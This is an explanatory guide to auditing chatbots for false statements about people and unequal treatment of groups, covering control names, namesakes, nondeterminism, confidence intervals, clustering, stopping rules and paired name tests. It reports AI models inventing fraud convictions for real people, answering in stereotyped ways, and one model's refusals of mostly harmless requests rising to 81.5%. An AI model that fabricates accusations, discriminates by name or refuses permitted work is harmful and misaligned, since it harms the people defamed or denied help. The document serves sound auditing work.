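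Including more leading questions than real users ask was acceptable, provided the results are corrected for the resulting bias. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for rare failures, in which auditors deliberately sample more of the situations likely to cause them and then make the same kind of correction.

The rates for open and leading questions also measure different harms. A client who asks who the accountant is and reads about a fraud conviction encounters a new accusation, while someone who asks what the accountant was convicted of has already heard it and the chatbot confirms it. If the rumour spreads, more people will ask the leading question, and the overall rate will rise even though the model has not changed.

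### Whether the auditor provoked the answer

Defendants object that people who report false answers provoked those answers. Google told the Delaware court that Robby Starbuck had purposely misused its AI tools to make them "hallucinate", according to *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, Reuters, 2025). Starbuck's lawyer called the argument "equal parts rank falsehood and victim blaming". Google's filing also complained that Starbuck had not given the exact prompts, according to Dataconomy. Google argued that if Starbuck had elicited the answers himself, this would "foreclose any claim for defamation", according to a Mind Matters (2025) opinion piece that quotes the motion and criticizes the company. Adams left the question open, so Google can raise it again.

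The objection has some force as a point about frequency. Williams and colleagues used two sets of prompts to predict whether a given misbehaviour would become more or less common in a new model. One set came from ordinary conversations, and the other consisted of prompts that OpenAI had collected because they had previously made its models misbehave. Where the real rate changed by at least half, predictions based on ordinary conversations got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the other set, which is barely better than chance. Questions chosen because they had produced bad answers are therefore a poor guide to what ordinary users see.

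The objection fails against a false answer to a neutral question, because "Who is X?" is the same text whether a client or an auditor's script sends it. Bot Mutiny reports that James Keene's amended complaint describes a search for his net worth that returned the reply that his name "refers to a criminal, not a celebrity with a known net worth". Keene did once plead guilty to a drug conspiracy, so this is not a clear example of a falsehood, but the search was not about crime.

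A provider can fairly ask how many wordings the auditor tried and dropped because they didn't produce the harmful claim. An auditor can prepare for this objection by fixing the list of wordings before the first run and publishing the whole list.

### What invented names can show

As a further defence, the auditor repeats the questions with invented control names in place of the accountant's. If the five leading wordings also produce a fraud conviction in 10% of runs for the invented names, the accountant's 10.7% comes mainly from the wording, because the model accepts the premise and makes up a crime for anybody. If they do so in only 0.1% of runs, the model links fraud to the accountant's name in particular, perhaps because of a web page or a namesake's conviction.

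In both cases the statement about the accountant is false and a reader may believe it, but the remedy differs. If the model makes up convictions for any name, blocking one claim about one person would not protect anyone else.

The invented names should resemble the accountant's in apparent sex, origin and commonness, because the model may respond to the group membership a name suggests. It is hard to be sure that a name belongs to nobody. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) screened its control names against Wikidata, a public database of notable people and things, but notes that some may match private individuals. An auditor should therefore use several dozen invented names, so that one match makes little difference. It also helps to include a few people who really were convicted. If the chatbot refuses to discuss their convictions as well, a filter may be the reason it doesn't accuse the accountant,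 and its answers would then be weak evidence of accuracy.

### The Staufer and Morehouse audit

Staufer and Morehouse compared 100 famous people with 100 invented names, which they made by recombining common first and last names and removing those that matched real people. They tested 50 attributes, including employer, mother's name, eye colour and criminal convictions.

The researchers had the models complete fragments instead of answering ordinary questions. One fragment was "Harry Potter's residence is Ho", where "Ho" is the start of the true answer, "Hogwarts". Other fragments ended in one of 20 random pairs of letters, such as "Po". The researchers used up to five phrasings of each attribute, so an attribute with one true value took about 105 fragments. If a model kept returning "Hogwarts" regardless of the letters, it associated the place strongly with the name. To remove answers that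 the model would give about anyone, the researchers subtracted its results for "this person". They then calculated a confidence score between 0 and 1, which is high when the completions converge on one value.

The eight models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.0, Grok-3, Cohere's Command A and three small open models: Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B. Gemini and Llama had the smallest gaps in confidence between famous and invented names. Ministral's confidence for invented names was near zero, which the researchers took as a sign of a built-in safeguard. The larger models were right more than 90% of the time about attributes such as sex and native language, but often less than 10% of the time about net worth or a step-parent's name.

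Invented names help separate knowledge from guessing because a model can't know anything about people who don't exist. If a model gives the same value for the invented names as for a real person, the value is probably a default or an inference from the name. If it converges on a value only for the real person, it has probably learned some association with that name, though the association can still be wrong. For the websites on which a person has an account, the average confidence was 0.57, but only 2% of the values were correct. A default can also be right by luck. For the number of people someone had killed, models answered "0" about 80% of the time. Auditors therefore need an outside record to check whether an answer is true, because consistency only shows that a model will repeat it.

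The researchers then let 303 residents of 19 EU countries test GPT-4o on their own names. Each chose three attributes, supplied the true values and judged the results. The model's top guess was correct 45% of the time overall, and at least 60% of the time for 11 attributes. It was right about sex or gender for 94% of those who checked, and about eye and hair colour for almost three quarters. It was right about occupation for only two of 30 people and date of birth for two of 44.

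The 45% accuracy depends on the mix of questions, as the accountant's 3% does. More than a third of participants chose sex or gender, which is easy to guess from a name. If each of the 47 attributes participants chose is weighted equally, accuracy falls to about 30%.

Some results suggest learned information and others suggest inference. Accuracy was 61% for details that participants had seen or put online and 32% for other details. It was 50% among people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28% among those who thought it did not. Having a rare name made little difference. Staufer and Morehouse also found that GPT-4o was fairly accurate about less common traits such as blue eyes, which is hard to explain if it guessed brown for everyone. But the fragments may have helped, because the random letter pairs always contained a vowel, so "bl" could appear only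 if a participant's true answer began with those letters. Subtracting the results for "this person" should remove some of that advantage, but perhaps not all.

Participants called only 4% of the outputs privacy violations, but 72% said they would want models to erase or correct personal data generated about them.

These percentages do not measure how often a chatbot would make false statements to clients, because clients do not type sentence fragments into it. Staufer and Morehouse say that their method cannot predict how often such details come up in daily use. They also reached the commercial models through APIs, which they describe as having fewer safety filters than the public chatbots. The models are also out of date, since researchers were already testing GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 by July 2026. The comparison of real and invented names is still worth copying, but the accuracy figures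 should not be applied to current products.

### When two people share a name

Suppose another accountant with the same name, in another city, really was convicted of fraud. A chatbot can now produce a false answer entirely from true facts, by attaching that conviction to the wrong person's career. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls this entity conflation. To decide whether an answer is false about the client's accountant, the auditor looks for details that identify one of the two:

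| What the answer contains | How to count it |
|---|---|
| The conviction, with the other city or firm | True, about the namesake |
| The conviction, with the accountant's own city or firm | False, about the accountant |
| The conviction, with no identifying detail | Unclear; count separately |
| A question about which person the user means | No false claim; count separately |

If 11 of the 18 answers identify the accountant and seven identify nobody, the pooled rate is between 1.8% and 3%. Those seven unclear answers can still do harm, because a client who typed the name with one accountant in mind will probably assume they are about that accountant.

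The auditor should first search court records and professional registers for namesakes, even if the name seems rare. Adding a city and an employer to the question makes it clearer who is meant but changes the question population, since many clients would type only the name. Staufer and Morehouse expect models to produce more personal data when a prompt contains more identifying detail. The auditor should therefore run both versions and weight them like any other kinds of question.

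### Selecting people for a larger audit

If the audit is about accountants in general, the auditor has to choose which ones to ask about. Choosing by prominence, for instance by Wikipedia page views, covers the people most users ask about, but the results don't extend to private individuals, about whom the model has seen much less text.

A random sample from a register supports a conclusion about everyone on it. If a professional body lists 20,000 accountants and the chatbot makes a false accusation against six of 200 drawn at random, the best estimate is that the same test would find about 600 in the whole register. That estimate depends on the number of runs per person. If the chatbot accuses somebody in 0.4% of answers to neutral questions, no accusation will appear in 30 runs almost nine times in ten. With 30 runs per person, the 600 are the people the chatbot would accuse at least once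 in those runs, and it may accuse many more at a lower rate.

The register of names must also suit the question. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) asked four models to recommend estate agents, car salespeople and insurance brokers in several European countries, and compared the names in 2,400 answers with a list of 939 professionals found through LinkedIn. Only 26 of the 939 appeared. Żatuchin, who works at the company Rankfor.AI, emphasises that the list matched 0.47% of the strings that looked like names, but most of those strings were not people. The list matched 6.8% of the mentions that his software identified as individuals. Even so, an auditor who checked only the list would have missed most of the people the models recommended. An auditor who puts each listed name into the question avoids this problem.

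Software can also miss people who are on the list. One Baltic car salesperson appeared in 19 answers but scored zero because the program did not recognise names that begin with a letter outside the basic English alphabet.

Choosing people who have complained is the quickest way to find serious errors and to test whether a provider corrected them. An auditor can't use this sample to estimate how common errors are, because everyone in it has already reported one. The error rate will also tend to fall on a second test even if the provider does nothing, because some of them complained after an unusually bad run of answers. An auditor who also wants to know how common errors are can add a random sample and report the two results separately.

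### A developer's test on private people

Developers sometimes run a version of this audit themselves. The developers of Apertus, a family of open language models from Swiss public research institutions, checked version 1.5 for defamation of private people before releasing it (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*). In one test, they used a two-stage prompt based on a lawsuit that had never happened. In the other, they looked for biographies accurate enough to identify a real person but wrong about that person's life. They ran both tests by hand in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian.

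The results varied greatly between languages and between names. The models mostly refused to write about private people. When they did answer, they added disclaimers or wrote something that readers could not reasonably connect with a real person. They also rejected the invented lawsuit almost every time, except in Serbian, which the team had included as a language with relatively little training data. An audit in English alone would have missed that failure, so the definition of the question population should include the languages people use.

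Xu and colleagues do not report how many names, wordings or runs they used, so nobody can calculate a rate from the test or tell whether the Serbian failures were frequent. The smaller model's caution about private people may be part of a general tendency to refuse. Its refusal rate on a benchmark of mostly harmless requests that look harmful rose from 3.6% to 81.5% over the later stages of training. The team judged the results better than those of other commonly used open models and did not block the release.

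## Estimating how often a false statement about one person appears

If the auditor collected another 600 answers from the chatbot using the same 20 wordings, the fraud claim would probably not appear in exactly 18 of them. The 3% is an estimate of an underlying rate, and a court or regulator needs to know how far off it could be. The possible error depends only partly on the number of answers.

### Why the same question gets different answers

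Even at temperature zero, when chance no longer picks the tokens, answers can differ because of the way computers add.

A computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding a second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then the 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A large language model performs billions of additions for every token, and tiny differences like this one reach the final scores.

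*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces most of this variation to batching, because the order in which the software adds numbers depends on the batch size. Identical batches give identical results, but users can't control how many other people are sending requests at the same time. The company gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

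Both birthplaces are correct, but the same kind of variation could produce a false statement about a less famous person. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains that a difference in the last digit of a score can change which token ranks first when the top two scores are close. One of those tokens could lead to a statement about a promotion and the other to a statement about a conviction. An audit therefore has to measure how often a false statement appears, even at temperature zero.

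An outside auditor cannot remove this variation. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed, the number that starts the random draws, makes the sampling repeatable but does not remove the effects of batching. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers after rewriting the software so that batch size no longer affected them, but only the provider can make that change, and in one test it raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. Hardware also matters. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the probability of the top token fluctuated several times more in one common 16-bit number format, BF16, than in another, FP16. In models that reason at length before answering, small early differences can grow into entirely different chains of reasoning. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation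 can also significantly affect text at temperatures above zero, though less so in short answers.

Lowering the temperature to get more consistent results is a mistake unless users get that temperature too. The audit would miss false claims that begin with a less likely token, while users would still see them.

### The interval around 18 in 600

The simplest model treats each run as a toss of a biased coin that produces the false claim with probability p. If the runs are independent, the number of false answers X in n runs follows the binomial distribution:

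P(X = x) = [n! / (x! (n − x)!)] × pˣ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

The observed rate, written p̂, then has a standard error of √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which is a typical distance between the estimate and the truth. For 18 false answers in 600, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points. Many reports take 1.96 standard errors on either side as a 95% confidence interval, here 1.6% to 4.4%. This method works badly when the count is small. With no false answers, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that the claim never appears.

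The Wilson interval avoids this. It consists of every true rate p for which the observed rate would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from p itself. Solving that condition for p gives:

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For the accountant, the interval is 1.9% to 4.7%. If the runs are independent, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of audits.

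The neutral wordings produced only two false answers in 450 runs, a rate of 0.4% with an interval of 0.1% to 1.6%. The highest plausible rate is about 13 times the lowest, which readers could not tell from the 0.4% alone.

### Runs of the same wording resemble one another

If something in the wording of "Can I trust [name] with my company's books?" prompts the fraud claim, it does so in every run, so 30 runs of that question are not 30 independent pieces of evidence about what the chatbot tells clients. Statisticians call this clustering and measure it with the intraclass correlation, r. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines r as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, which in this audit are the wordings. The wording makes no difference when r is 0, and when r is 1 each wording produces the claim either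 always or never, so a second run adds no information.

The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of the estimate. With m runs of each wording it is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

If r is 0.2 and each wording is run 30 times, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, so the 600 answers carry about as much information as 600/6.8 ≈ 88 independent ones. Using 88 in the Wilson formula widens the interval from 1.9–4.7% to about 1–9%. A provider still couldn't dismiss the false statement as a one-in-a-thousand accident, but the accountant's lawyer couldn't say whether it reaches one client in 11 or one in 100.

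The wider interval is approximate. Kaur (2026) warns in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the design effect corrects a variance, so putting the reduced number into a binomial formula gives only a rough guide. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each wording has its own rate and the rates follow a beta distribution, a curve that can be bell-shaped or lopsided.

The auditor should estimate r from the audit's own answers, since it can vary greatly. The estimate is zero if the 18 false answers are spread almost evenly over the wordings, but about 0.59 if all 18 come from one wording, which gives a design effect of about 18. Żatuchin measured an r of 0.258 in his audit of which professionals chatbots recommend. With 20 answers per prompt, the design effect was 5.9, so his 2,400 answers gave as much information as 407 independent ones. He put each prompt to four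 different models, so the correlation for a single model could be higher or lower.

A result can lose statistical significance after correction for clustering. Żatuchin's English prompts produced a named person in 36.7% of answers, compared with 15.6% for translations of the same prompts. If all the answers were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about seven times in a million. After he corrected for clustering, the probability was 7.4%, above the conventional 5% threshold.

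Correlations are even stronger on some other tasks. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy* (2026) reports values from 0.59 to 0.95 on a coding test. These values may overstate the problem for false statements, because a model either can or can't solve many programming exercises, but it may occasionally make a false claim under many wordings.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, showed the danger of ignoring clusters in AI testing. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the usual one. He also urged developers to report uncertainty, at a time when most published only a score.

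### The same answers, two target quantities

Whether an auditor needs this correction depends on what the rate is supposed to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The two measures need different intervals.

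The difference is greatest when one wording produced all 18 false answers. If the target is the average rate over these 20 wordings, the only uncertainty is how close that wording's true rate is to the observed 60%, and the standard error of the 3% estimate is about 0.45 percentage points. If the target is the rate over all the questions clients might ask, the auditor has in effect found one bad wording among 20, and the standard error is about 3 points. The usual binomial formula gives 0.7 points, which is wrong for both targets.

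In a case like this, the auditor can resample the wordings by drawing 20 at random from the list, allowing repeats, calculating the rate for that draw, and doing this thousands of times. Because about 36% of the draws miss the one wording that produces the false statement, the interval reaches zero. Żatuchin used 10,000 draws of whole prompts for one part of his study and found that drawing individual answers instead would have made the intervals about a third too narrow.

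NIST also recommends generalized linear mixed models, which estimate an underlying tendency for each question and the spread between questions. These often give narrower intervals but require more assumptions about the data. They also separate variation in repeated results for the same question from variation between questions. The language models NIST tested averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning exercises. On the set about data tables, results for the same question were more consistent than on the other set, but performance varied more between questions. In an audit of false claims, a similar comparison would help the provider decide whether to look for a few dangerous wordings or a general weakness.

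An auditor can also lose track of what they are counting. Kaur cites a report that Claude 2, a 2023 model from Anthropic, gave a harmful result for four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but reported the number of prompts rather than the number of harmful answers, so readers can't calculate what share of answers was harmful. "Four of our 20 wordings produced the fraud claim" has the same defect, because it could mean four false answers or 120.

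### When to add wordings and when to add runs

For k wordings with m runs each, the variance of the estimated rate is:

variance = p(1 − p) × [ r/k + (1 − r)/(k × m) ]

Adding wordings shrinks both terms, while running the same wordings more times shrinks only the second. However many runs the auditor adds, the estimate cannot be more precise than one from k/r independent answers, which is 100 for 20 wordings and r = 0.2. The audit of the accountant is already close to that limit, since its answers are equivalent to 88 independent ones.

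| Wordings | Runs of each | Total answers | Worth in independent answers | 95% interval if the observed rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 600 | 88 | 1.0% to 9.0% |
| 20 | 60 | 1,200 | 94 | 1.0% to 8.7% |
| 40 | 30 | 1,200 | 176 | 1.3% to 6.7% |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 214 | 1.4% to 6.2% |
| 200 | 3 | 600 | 429 | 1.8% to 5.1% |

Doubling the runs adds almost no information, while spreading the original 600 over 60 wordings more than doubles the information without adding queries. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows the same limit for a single item. When models judged each item of a test called VerifyBench ten times, the ten judgments carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

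The two terms are equal when m = (1 − r)/r, which is four runs if r is 0.2. Well beyond that number, the auditor should add wordings. New wordings take work, though, because someone has to write them and estimate how often people use them. If a new wording costs c times as much as a run, the most economical number of runs per wording is:

m = √( c × (1 − r)/r )

If r is 0.2 and a wording costs as much as 25 runs, the best number is ten runs per wording. A sensible procedure is to start with a pilot of perhaps five runs per wording, estimate r, and then settle the design.

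Extra runs are the better choice when r is close to zero or when the dispute concerns one particular question. James Keene's case against Google largely concerns what appeared after a search for his net worth. An auditor would repeat that exact search, because testing 40 other phrasings would not improve the estimate of its rate.

The number of answers an auditor needs depends on the precision required. Estimating a rate of about 3% to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,100 independent answers, or 3,100 if the design effect is 2.8. Comparisons need more answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a provider has halved a 3% rate after a complaint, the auditor needs about 1,500 independent answers from before the change and 1,500 from after it. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, Kaur gives a figure of 4,670 each. Using the same wordings both times reduces the number needed, because differences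 between wordings largely cancel when the auditor compares each wording with itself.

Official guidance supports this kind of planning but was written for other tests. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from an international network of government bodies that test AI, tells outside evaluators to run several trials per item, calculate in advance how many items they need, and report intervals. It mainly concerns what models can do and expressly excludes tests of how likely they are to behave in a certain way, which is what an audit of false statements measures. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidance on benchmarks in January 2026. The same arithmetic applies to false statements, but no regulator has yet said what precision it would accept for them.

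### When the claim never appears

Suppose the auditor runs 300 independent questions and the fraud claim never turns up. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of 300 clean answers is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation on the right is known as the rule of three. For 300 runs, the bound is about 1%. About 74% of such audits would miss a statement that appears once in 1,000 answers, and it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

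| Clean runs, none false | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 3% | Chance if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 54% | 98% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.01% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | practically zero | 5% |

Providers often answer a complaint by reporting that they could not reproduce the statement. If the provider discloses how many times it tried, the table shows how strong that evidence is. Even if the model still makes the statement 3% of the time, 20 attempts are slightly more likely than not to miss it, so 20 failures to reproduce it hardly show that the provider has fixed anything. A hundred failures in a row are about 21 times as likely if the model no longer makes the statement as they are if it still does so 3% of the time. Neither result is much evidence that the client's screenshot was forged, because a genuine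 but rare answer would be just as hard to reproduce.

Clustering also weakens the evidence from runs that produce no false statements. If the 300 runs consist of 30 runs of each of ten wordings, and r is 0.2, a beta-binomial model gives an upper bound of about 3.3% instead of 1%. The shortcut of dividing 300 by the design effect gives 6.6%, which shows why Kaur advises against it here. However many runs the auditor does, they don't limit the rate for kinds of question that were left out.

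A single false answer can support both the provider and the complainant. Suppose a false statement used to appear in 1% of answers and the provider says it has halved that rate. An auditor then finds one false answer in 520 independent runs. The expected number is about five at the old rate and between two and three at the halved rate, and Kaur calculates that the auditor's result is almost seven times as likely at the halved rate. The result also proves that the statement still appears after the complaint.

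### Stopping at the first striking answer

A lawyer who only has to prove that the chatbot made a statement can reasonably keep asking until it does, and then stop. The same procedure ruins an estimate of the rate. If the first false answer comes on run N, the obvious estimate is 1/N, and lucky early hits pull its average upwards:

average of 1/N = −p ln(p) / (1 − p)

If a model makes the false statement in 3% of runs, auditors who stop the first time it appears will report a rate of 10.8% on average. Three in a hundred of them will see it on the first run and report a rate of 100%.

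One remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance. Another is to continue until the kth false answer, with k chosen in advance and at least two, and estimate the rate as (k − 1)/(N − 1), where N is the total number of runs. This estimate is correct on average if the runs are independent. If the 18th false answer had come on run 600 under this plan, the estimate would be 17/599, or 2.8%.

Checking the results repeatedly also makes a false alarm more likely, even if the auditor isn't waiting for a shocking answer, because each check is another opportunity to stop on a chance fluctuation. Suppose the auditor tests after every batch of runs whether the rate differs from some benchmark, using a threshold that gives a false alarm 5% of the time in a single test, and stops as soon as a result crosses it. The chance of a false alarm is about 14% with five checks and about 19% with ten.

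Sequential methods allow for those opportunities. The statistician Abraham Wald developed one of the best known, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. Suppose a rival chatbot makes the claim in 1% of answers, and the accountant wants to show that this one is more like 3%. The auditor starts with a ratio of 1 and updates it after every run:

- after a false answer, multiply by 0.03/0.01 = 3;
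- after a clean answer, multiply by 0.97/0.99 ≈ 0.98.

The ratio measures how much better the 3% rate explains all the answers so far than the 1% rate does. If the true rate is 1%, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the auditor checks it. The auditor can therefore stop when it reaches 20 and reject the 1% rate. If the true rate is 3%, reaching 20 takes at most about 310 runs on average. If the first 147 answers are all clean, the ratio falls below 1/20 and the auditor can abandon the 3% rate.

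The test assumes independent runs, so the auditor should draw a wording at random for each run rather than finish one wording before starting the next. The test also shows only which rate fits better. To estimate the rate, the auditor can use a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true rate. Each interval is wider than an ordinary one for the same number of runs because the auditor is free to stop at any moment.

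An opponent can't tell from the final figures which stopping rule the auditor followed, so the auditor should write the rule down and date it before the first run. The rule should cover what happens if the money runs out or the provider cuts off access early.

### From a rate to the people who see the claim

A rate of 3% sounds small to someone who pictures a single conversation. If N people each ask once, independently, the chance that at least one of them sees the claim is:

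P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With 50 askers and a rate of 3%, that is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%.

| Rate | 10 askers | 50 askers | 500 askers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 3% | 26% | 78% | almost 100% |
| 9% | 61% | 99% | almost 100% |

If the accountant's true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 9%, the chance that at least one of 50 clients saw the claim could be anywhere from 39% to 99%. An expert who gave a court only the 78% figure would overstate what the audit found.

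The estimate also depends on whether the people asking choose their questions independently. Suppose again that one wording out of 20 produced all the false answers, in 60% of its runs. If each of the 50 clients picks one of the 20 wordings at random, the chance that at least one sees the claim is still 78%. But if they all copy the same question from a guide to choosing an accountant, about 30 of the 50 will read that their accountant is a convicted fraudster if the guide uses that wording, and probably none will if it uses any of the others.

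## Comparing what is said about different groups

Someone might complain that a chatbot speaks worse of Turkish accountants than of British ones. Unlike the fraud claim about one accountant, this complaint is about a pattern across many answers, each of which may be defensible by itself. The auditor has to decide what counts as worse and then measure it for both groups.

| What differs | Example | Quantity to report |
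|---|---|---|
| Derogatory statements | An answer calls people of one nationality dishonest | The share of answers with such a statement about each group, and the difference |
| Stereotyped descriptions | Stories about women give them caring jobs more often than stories about men do | The difference in how often a trait or job from a fixed list appears |
| Unequal recommendations | The chatbot advises against hiring people from one group | The difference in the share of favourable recommendations |
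| Omissions | Lists of good accountants contain hardly any women | The group's share of the names mentioned, divided by its share of a suitable register |

A single answer is weak evidence of omissions. If women make up 40% of a register of accountants, a list of five drawn from it at random will contain only men about 8% of the time. But if women make up 10% of the names over several hundred answers, the ratio of their share of the names to their share of the register is 0.25, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

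### Changing only the name

The usual method is the paired test from housing and hiring research. The auditor writes a question, such as "I'm thinking of hiring Mehmet as my accountant. What should I watch out for?", and sends it once with "Mehmet" and once with "Oliver". Everything else stays the same, including any information the chatbot has about the user. A grader who can't see the name then marks whether each answer raises doubts about the accountant's honesty.

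Suppose 400 pairs give these results:

| | Doubts about Oliver | No doubts about Oliver |
|---|---|---|
| **Doubts about Mehmet** | 30 pairs | 34 pairs |
| **No doubts about Mehmet** | 16 pairs | 320 pairs |

The chatbot raises doubts about Mehmet in 64 answers (16%) and about Oliver in 46 (11.5%), a difference of 4.5 percentage points. In 350 of the pairs both answers got the same mark, so those pairs don't favour either name. If the name made no difference, the other 50 should split about evenly, like 50 tosses of a fair coin. They split 34 to 16. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, measures how unusual that is:

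χ² = (34 − 16)² / (34 + 16) = 6.48

A value this large would arise by chance about 1.1% of the time. An exact coin-toss calculation gives 1.5%, which is the safer figure because so few pairs differ. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 1.1 to 7.9 percentage points.

An auditor who ignored the pairing and compared 64 in 400 with 46 in 400 would get a p-value of 0.065 and might report no significant difference. Pairing helps because some questions lead to suspicion of anyone, and comparing two answers to the same question removes the variation between questions.

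Clustering affects pairs too, so 400 different questions provide more information than 20 questions with 20 pairs each. The auditor should also send the two versions close together and in random order, in case the system changes during the audit. Sending some questions twice with the same name helps check the procedure. The two answers will sometimes differ, but if the second is consistently worse, something other than the name is affecting the results.

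### Two names are not two groups

The 400 pairs show that this chatbot probably treats "Mehmet" worse than "Oliver", but not that it treats Turkish men worse than British men, because the audit contains only one name from each group. Perhaps a man named Mehmet was at the centre of a widely reported fraud, or the chatbot treats "Oliver" better than most British names.

Suppose the rates for individual names typically lie four percentage points above or below their group's average. Two names picked at random, one from each group, would then show a gap of at least 4.5 points in about 45% of audits, even if the two groups had the same average. Collecting more answers about Mehmet and Oliver would not help, because the result would still concern only two names. This would be true even with 4,000 pairs that split in the same proportions, which would give a p-value below one in a trillion.

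If the auditor spreads the 400 pairs over 20 names from each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups falls from about 5.9 points to about 2.2. A difference of 4.5 points would then have an interval of roughly 0.3 to 8.7. This interval is wider than the one for the two names alone, but it measures the difference between the groups.

A mixed model estimates the effects of group, name and question together. If P is the probability that an answer raises doubts, the model is:

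log[ P / (1 − P) ] = β₀ + β₁G + uₙ + vₜ + wₜG

G is 1 for a Turkish name and 0 for a British one, so β₁ is the average effect of the group. The term uₙ allows each name to have its own tendency, and vₜ does the same for each template, the fixed text around the name. The last term, wₜG, allows the group effect to vary between templates, since a question about money might bring out a difference that a question about punctuality does not. The model treats u, v and w as random draws from bell curves and estimates each curve's width.

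The left side is the logarithm of the odds. If we ignore the other terms, rates of 16% and 11.5% give a β₁ of about 0.38, so a Turkish name multiplies the odds of a doubtful answer by about 1.5. If the audit has only one name per group, G and uₙ always change together, so no software can separate them.

### What a name tells a model

Even with 20 names per group, the names may differ in more than ethnicity. For *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (2017), Gaddis asked Americans which race they associated with various names. They were more likely to read a name as Black if it was common among the children of less educated Black mothers (DaShawn, Tanisha) than among those of highly educated Black mothers (Jalen, Nia). An audit that compares DaShawn with a middle-class white name therefore varies class along with race.

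Names also suggest age, because naming fashions change, and religion, as with Mehmet, a Turkish form of Muhammad. Some names belong to celebrities. Rare names appear less often in the training text and break into more tokens, so a model may respond differently to a name because it is unusual.

To validate a list of names, the auditor can begin with birth or census records, which show how many bearers of each name belong to the group and when they were born. A survey can show which group people infer from each name. The auditor can also match the two groups' lists on age, social class and frequency, and remove names associated with famous people. The model may read names differently from survey respondents, so the auditor can also ask it, in a separate conversation, which group each name suggests. If the model treats three in ten of the Turkish names like British ones, a real gap of 10 points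 will show up as seven.

Haim, Salinas and Nyarko applied this design to large language models in *What's in a Name?* (2024). They used 42 templates to ask several models for advice about a named person, for instance in a negotiation over a car. Names associated with Black women received the least favourable results. Including a relevant number in the question counteracted the differences, while other details had inconsistent effects. The models apparently used the name to infer information missing from the question. An audit that uses only vague questions may therefore find larger gaps than people see when they supply the facts.

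An explicit label, such as "a Turkish accountant", makes clear which group the auditor means. But it also changes the question, because mentioning nationality suggests that it matters. A label may also make a model's answers more cautious. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which models produced neutral statements about groups but made decisions that followed stereotypes. Finding no difference between groups with labels therefore doesn't rule out a difference with names, and an auditor who tests both should report the results separately.

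### Hundreds of comparisons

An audit of 15 nationalities allows 105 pairwise comparisons, even with only one topic and one language. If an auditor runs 100 tests at the 5% level and no real differences exist, about five will look significant. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is more than 99%. A report that describes only those five results would be misleading.

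Alexander and colleagues made a deliberately wide search of this kind, covering 268 everyday activities from the American Time Use Survey, a US government study of how people spend their days. They tested each activity for differences by race, gender identity and political ideology, which made 804 combinations. For each combination, GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario with two reasonable actions, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The model then chose between them while playing 20 invented people from each group. The researchers recorded the gap between the groups that chose an action most and least often.

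The gap between the highest and lowest group rates is never negative, so chance alone produces a large one. With six racial groups of 20 characters each, the gap would average about 28 percentage points even if the true rate were 50% in every group. The researchers therefore simulated groups with equal rates and kept a scenario only if fewer than 5% of the simulations produced a gap as large as the real one. This left 506 cases, including one in which female characters were more likely than male characters to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger.

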